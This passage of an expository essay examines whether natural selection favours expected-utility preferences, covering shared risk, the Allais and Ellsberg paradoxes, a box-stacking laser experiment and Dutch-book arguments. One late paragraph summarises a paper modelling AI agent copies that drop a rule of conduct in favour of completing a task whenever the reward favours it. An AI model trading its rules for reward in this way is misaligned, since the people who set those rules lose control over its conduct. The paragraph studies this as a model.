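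Sadowski and Sarver show that hidden actions can reproduce a pattern that Maurice Allais proposed in 1953. Many people prefer 3 units for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4 to a 25 per cent chance of 3. The second pair divides the chances in the first by four, so expected utility requires the same ranking in both pairs. Sadowski and Sarver's example has two possible offspring functions, ½√(z + 2) and √(z + 0.1), where z is the number of units.

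- With the better function for each option, 3 for certain is worth 1.76 and the 80 per cent chance of 4 is worth 1.68.
- At the lower chances the other function becomes the better one, and the 20 per cent chance of 4 wins by 0.811 to 0.810.

The reversal occurs in the second case too, though the margin is tiny. The theory is flexible enough that it needs independent evidence about which adjustments people or animals can make. But as long as all risk is private, it rules out a mixture of two gambles being worth more than the average of their values, though the mixture can be worth less.

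### Stacking boxes under a laser

The models disagree about shared risk, so we turn to how people behave. In a short online post, *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) suggested that Robson's theory might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague and ecological collapse. But these dangers differ in many ways besides whether they are shared, including how familiar they are and how much control people feel they have over them.

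Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino (2024) ran a more controlled test, which Robson and Robalino describe. Oprea and Robalino first proved that if shared risk to offspring slows growth, selection should make people dislike having their consumption rise and fall with everyone else's. If shared risk is neutral, as in Robatto and Szentes's model without disasters, people should not care whether their consumption moves with everyone else's.

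Participants stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. A participant whose stack escaped earned a fixed sum per box, and one whose stack was hit earned nothing. Someone neutral to risk would stack 25. Each participant did this once alone and once in one of three social versions:

- In LEAD, the participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and one laser fired at all 31.
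- In POS, the participant chose only her own stack after seeing the stacks of 30 others, and one laser again fired at everyone.
- NEG was the same as POS, except that the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so that a low shot tended to hit the others and miss her.

For any given stack, the participant's own odds were the same in every version, so someone who maximised the expected utility of her own earnings would stack the same number in each.

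Participants stacked 19.5 boxes on average when alone. They took less risk in LEAD and in POS, and both differences were statistically significant. In NEG they took slightly more risk than when alone, but that difference was not significant.

The effect seems to be small. Robson and Robalino measure risk-taking by the exponent r in a utility function xʳ, and report that it falls by 0.0118 in LEAD, from a level of 0.738. That would amount to about a fifth of a box, though they compare it to the usual gap between men and women. The figures are not quite consistent, since a stack of 19.5 boxes implies an exponent of about 0.64 rather than 0.738, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. They also do not give the number of participants.

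Caution in LEAD might come from reluctance to gamble with other people's money, but that cannot explain the caution in POS, where the choice affected nobody else. Participants in POS might have been more cautious because they imitated the stacks they saw or found the busier screen confusing, but participants in NEG saw the same kind of screen and the extra caution disappeared. This is good evidence that the correlation itself mattered, although a significant result in POS and an insignificant one in NEG do not by themselves show that the two differ.

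A concern for status is harder to rule out. If someone cares more about getting ahead of others than about not falling behind them, a win is worth less to her when everybody wins, so she too would take less risk in POS. Such a concern could have evolved through competition for mates or allies, even without population-wide disasters.

Robson's theory is also hard to apply to a group of 31, because in a big population, sharing one's luck with 30 others has almost no effect on a type's growth. Suppose a type consists of 100 equal groups, and each group tosses its own coin to get 2 or 4 offspring. The variance of the type's average is then a hundredth of what it would be with one toss for everyone, and the growth factor falls by about 0.002 instead of 0.17. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may have evolved a rule of thumb, a dislike of sharing the fortunes of those around them, that carries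 over to small groups. This is plausible if a bad year for the neighbours usually meant a bad year for the whole region. Hunter-gatherer groups typically had about 30 members, so the group in the experiment is about the right size to trigger such a rule.

Comparing age groups would be a better test, because Robson and Samuelson's model predicts that young people will seek shared risks to income and older people will avoid them. A concern for status gives no obvious reason to expect that change with age.

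## Does selection then produce expected-utility agents?

The answer depends on whose preferences we mean, the type's or the individual's, and on what we count as an outcome.

### The type and its members

A type behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Its long-run growth rate, Σₛ πₛ ln mₛ, is a probability-weighted average of the logarithm of its growth factor, so the growth factor is the outcome and the logarithm is the utility function. The reversal among gambles R, C and S is consistent with this. When individuals toss private coins between S and C, the type gets growth factors that neither S nor C produces by itself. For the type this is a new gamble, not a mixture of S and C, so the independence axiom doesn't apply to it.

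But a type doesn't choose anything. Its members do, and their own odds don't tell them enough. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, considers a gamble that gives an individual 9 offspring or 1, with equal probability. Many different arrangements fit that description:

- If the risk is private, the type's growth factor is 5.
- If the risk is shared, the growth factor is 3.
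- If each individual has a 75 per cent chance of 9 in good years and a 25 per cent chance in bad ones, the average is 7 or 3, and the growth factor is about 4.6.

The three gambles give an individual the same odds, so no utility function over her own offspring can rank them differently. Therefore, no such function will reliably lead her to the choices that selection favours.

### Counting offspring relative to the average

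Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, restores expected utility for the individual by changing what counts as an outcome. Curry's individuals care about relative offspring, which is their own number of offspring divided by the population average in the same environment.

To see why this works, suppose a population averages mₛ offspring in environment s, and a small fraction ε of it switches to an option that averages nₛ. The long-run growth rate changes by approximately

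ε(Σₛ πₛ nₛ/mₛ − 1).

The sum is the option's expected relative offspring. If it exceeds 1, growth rises when a few more individuals take the option. So in the best mixture, the sum is at most 1 for every option and exactly 1 for every option in use.

The gambles R, C and S show how the scores depend on what everyone else is doing.

| What the population does | Score of R | Score of C | Score of S |
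|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes R | 1 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| Everyone takes S | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1 |
| Half take R, half take C | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

Individuals in the evenly split population average 2.5 offspring in both rainy and clear years. R and C each score 1 and S scores 0.84, so no individual can do better by changing only her own choice. This makes the even split a Nash equilibrium. Curry proves that the equilibrium is unique and gives the type its highest growth rate.

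The independence axiom also holds again. With the rest of the population fixed, a coin toss between S and C scores 0.92, halfway between the scores of S and C, and a toss between R and C scores 1, so the two tosses rank in the same order as S and R.

Measuring offspring relative to the population average also removes the puzzle about dominated gambles. A type whose members are split between the private gamble on 2 or 4 and the shared gamble on 2.1 or 4.1 grows faster than a type whose members all take the same one, and it grows fastest when about 30 per cent take the shared gamble. In that population the shared gamble yields 0.77 or 1.23 times the average, while the private one yields between 0.6 and 1.47 times the average, so neither dominates the other.

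### What the repair costs

The individual's utility now depends on what other people do. S is better than R if everyone else takes R, but worse if everyone else takes S. Someone choosing before the rain comes also has to predict the others' average number of offspring in each kind of year. Okasha thinks most organisms probably can't do this, and Heller and Nehama make a similar objection about most of our evolutionary past. Individuals could also overshoot. If everyone took R last year and each responds by switching to C, they will all want to switch back the year after.

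Selection might still produce a rough substitute. Robson and Robalino point out that under Curry's utility, an extra child is worth less when other people have many children, so individuals dislike doing well and badly at the same times as everyone else. An inherited dislike of shared risk, of the kind the laser experiment looked for, could move people towards the optimum without anyone having to count children.

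Curry's version of expected utility redescribes outcomes but fixes the description in advance, so an individual who took S in the evenly split population would violate it. If the description could be chosen after the fact, some description would fit almost any choice, and expected utility would be trivially true.

### Fitness and utility

According to Okasha, Robson and Curry are compatible because they agree about which choices selection favours. They differ in what they count as the outcome, which is an individual's own number of offspring for Robson and that number relative to the population for Curry. Okasha compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between relatives, in which each does better by defecting but selection may favour cooperation. Selection can produce that cooperation by making people care about their kin. Making them care about how their number of offspring compares with the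 population's is much harder, so Okasha finds it quite plausible that evolution tends to produce creatures that violate expected utility, though he gives no definitive answer.

Okasha also connects Robson's model to an old dispute about risk aversion. In a story by Bengt Hansson (1988), a professional gambler chooses one copy of a book for certain over a coin toss for three copies or none. An economist calls him risk-averse, but the gambler replies that he has no use for a second copy. Allais likewise distinguished disliking risk from getting less out of each extra unit. Orthodox theorists reject the distinction because they treat utility as a summary of choices, so the curvature of the utility function cannot have two separate causes.

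In biology we can separate the two causes, because we can measure the curvature of ψ without using gambles, by feeding animals different amounts and counting their young. The curvature of ψ is therefore a different fact from the curvature of the logarithm, which penalises shared risk, and this supports Allais's distinction.

Okasha goes further and argues that evolution is most closely linked to non-expected utility theories, many of which weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. He draws on John McNamara (1995), who showed that selection favours the type that maximises a weighted average of its offspring across environments. Each environment's weight is proportional to its probability divided by the population's average number of offspring there. If everyone has 2 offspring in bad years and 4 in good years, and the two are equally common, bad years get a weight of 2/3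 and good years 1/3.

The resemblance is only partial. In non-expected utility theories, the weights usually come from the individual's own gamble, so these theories too would treat the three versions of the 9-or-1 gamble alike. McNamara's weights come from how the whole population fares. Okasha also cites experiments by John Kagel and colleagues in which rats violated the independence axiom in roughly the way people do. But if each rat's food depends on its own draw, the risk is private. Robson's original model predicts expected utility in that case, so hidden actions would explain the rats' behavior better than shared risk does.

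### A population of different temperaments

In Heller and Nehama's model, the population reaches nearly the best growth rate without anyone keeping track of the average. Each generation chooses between a safe number of offspring and one shared gamble. Individuals differ in relative risk aversion, the coefficient ρ in the utility function x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ). Someone with ρ = 0 is neutral to risk. Someone with ρ = 1 has logarithmic utility and values a gamble at its geometric mean, while someone with ρ = 2 values it at its harmonic mean, which is lower.

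Suppose ρ is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the choice is again between 2 offspring for certain and a shared gamble on 1 or 5. Growth is fastest if two thirds of the population gamble. Everyone with ρ below about 1.35 gambles, which is 67 per cent of the population, even though nobody randomises or looks at what the others are doing.

To test this more widely, Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices with randomly drawn odds and payoffs.

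| Population | Loss relative to the best growth factor |
|---|---|
| Everyone neutral to risk (ρ = 0) | 7.7% |
| Everyone with logarithmic utility (ρ = 1) | 2.1% |
| Everyone with ρ = 2 | 7.6% |
| ρ spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

The exact optimum requires more complicated preferences. Under it, the median individual prefers 3 offspring for certain to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of 1.5 and a 25 per cent chance of 20. But if each option is replaced by a coin toss between that option and an even chance of 10 or 15 offspring, the same individual prefers the coin toss that includes the gamble, which violates the independence axiom. Heller and Nehama conjecture that the extra brainpower such preferences demand would outweigh the remaining 0.14 per cent advantage. They may be right, but if the preferences demanded no extra brainpower, the advantage would compound, and a type with the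 exact optimum would become about four times as numerous as its rival over a thousand generations.

As with the coat colours, a single inherited rule has to produce the full range of temperaments. The model also covers only one risky option at a time.

These individuals do not maximise expected utility in every respect, either. They are all neutral to private risk in offspring, but most are averse to shared risk, so most need one utility function for private risk and another for shared risk. Heller and Nehama therefore recover expected utility for shared gambles, but not across all the gambles a person might face.

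### When news arrives

Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, ask how the individuals favoured by selection respond to new information. They illustrate their answer with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds one black ball and two others, each of which may be red or yellow. Most people prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, a counterpart of the independence axiom, because adding yellow as a winning colour improves both bets equally and so should not change which is better.

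Suppose the whole population faces the same urn, but each individual draws her own ball and puts it back. The urn is equally likely to contain zero, one or two yellow balls, and a winning bet yields 3 offspring. The table gives the type's average offspring for each bet.

| Bet | No yellow balls | One yellow ball | Two yellow balls | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
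| Black or yellow | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 |
| Red or yellow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Selection favours the choices people usually make. A type that bets on red alone dies out the first time the urn has no red balls, whereas a bet on red and yellow together always wins for two thirds of the type.

Suppose each individual learns privately whether her own ball is yellow, and can then choose between black and red. An individual whose ball is not yellow should choose red if yellow would have won, and black if it would not. In both cases she carries out the plan that was best at the start, which decision theorists call dynamic consistency. But her choice still depends on whether yellow would have won. This violates what they call consequentialism (not the ethical theory), the requirement that choices ignore outcomes that can no longer occur.

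This is because other members of her type do hold yellow balls. If yellow wins, they do well when the urn has many yellow balls, so she adds most to the type's growth by betting on red, which does well when yellow balls are scarce. If yellow pays nothing, they have no such gain for her to balance. In an earlier version of the paper, Sadowski and Sarver (2020) explain that others of her type are experiencing, at that moment, the outcomes that did not happen to her.

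The violation occurs only if the news is private. If everyone learned how many yellow balls the urn contained, all members of the type would be in the same situation, and the criterion's ranking of the remaining options would not depend on what could have happened otherwise.

### Can anyone exploit such individuals?

A common defence of expected utility is that people who violate it can be led into a sure loss. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents a family of theorems as showing that anyone who avoids certain self-defeating choices must have coherent preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

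In the urn example, suppose Anna holds a ticket that wins on black or yellow, and pays a small fee to exchange it for one that wins on red or yellow. She then learns that her ball isn't yellow. If she now ignores yellow and prefers black to red, she will pay a second fee to switch to black. She would have been better off keeping her first ticket, whatever the colour of her ball. If she instead prefers red to black, a trader could exploit her in the same way with tickets that pay nothing on yellow.

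The individuals in Sadowski and Sarver's model avoid this loss. They pay the first fee, if it is small enough, because the new plan raises their type's growth. They refuse the second exchange because they stick to that plan. The loss comes from combining Ellsberg's preferences with consequentialism, and selection produces those preferences without consequentialism. John Wentworth observes in *Some existing selection theorems* that theorems of this kind often assume that an agent has no internal state. The individuals in this model have one because they remember their plan.

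Suppose a trader offers individuals a private gamble on 2 or 4 offspring in exchange for a shared gamble on 2.1 or 4.1. He gains 0.1 offspring per individual on average, but he loses 0.9 per individual in a bad year and gains 1.1 in a good one. He is therefore selling insurance, and the 0.1 is his premium.

### Selection without births

Sadowski and Sarver point out that selection can also work through imitation, the reallocation of resources or reinforcement. Economists have derived similar dynamics for all three, but without emphasising shared risk. Sadowski and Sarver only suspect that their results extend to these cases. The extension depends mainly on whether success multiplies in the same way as offspring do.

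*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies a related model to AI agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Suppose that only rewarded copies multiply, and that completing the task earns the reward in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule earns it in the rest. The population then grows fastest when 80 per cent of copies choose the task. This result requires that copies inherit the policy, that rewards determine which copies multiply, and that the same choice earns the reward for every copy in a given generation. If rewards were independent across copies, always choosing the task would be best. If the reward is common to all copies in half of generations and independent in the rest, the best share is 88 per cent. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but they say these do not establish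 that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

Wealth multiplies as offspring do, but private risk affects it differently. *Weird Things About Money* gives the example of an investment that triples the money half the time and loses all of it otherwise. Someone who maximises expected money invests everything each time, and has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten rounds. Under the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, an investor stakes a quarter of her wealth each time, and it typically grows by about 6 per cent a round. This difference remains even if every investor's luck is independent, because an investor who has tripled her money still makes one bet, whereas a parent's three children each face a separate risk. Selection by wealth therefore favours logarithmic utility for private as well as shared risks, unless investors pool their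 funds or spread them over many independent bets.

Suppose that a rule spreads by imitation, but only a tenth of its followers reconsider each year, so that its number of followers is multiplied by 0.9 plus a tenth of their average payoff. A shared payoff of 2 or 4 then multiplies the number by 1.1 or 1.3, compared with 1.2 for a private one. A bonus of about 0.04 in each outcome compensates for sharing the risk, compared with 0.16 when everyone reconsiders each year. The slower the copying, the closer selection comes to favouring the highest average payoff, whether or not people share the risk. The same should be true of reinforcement when each success changes a learner's habits only slightly.
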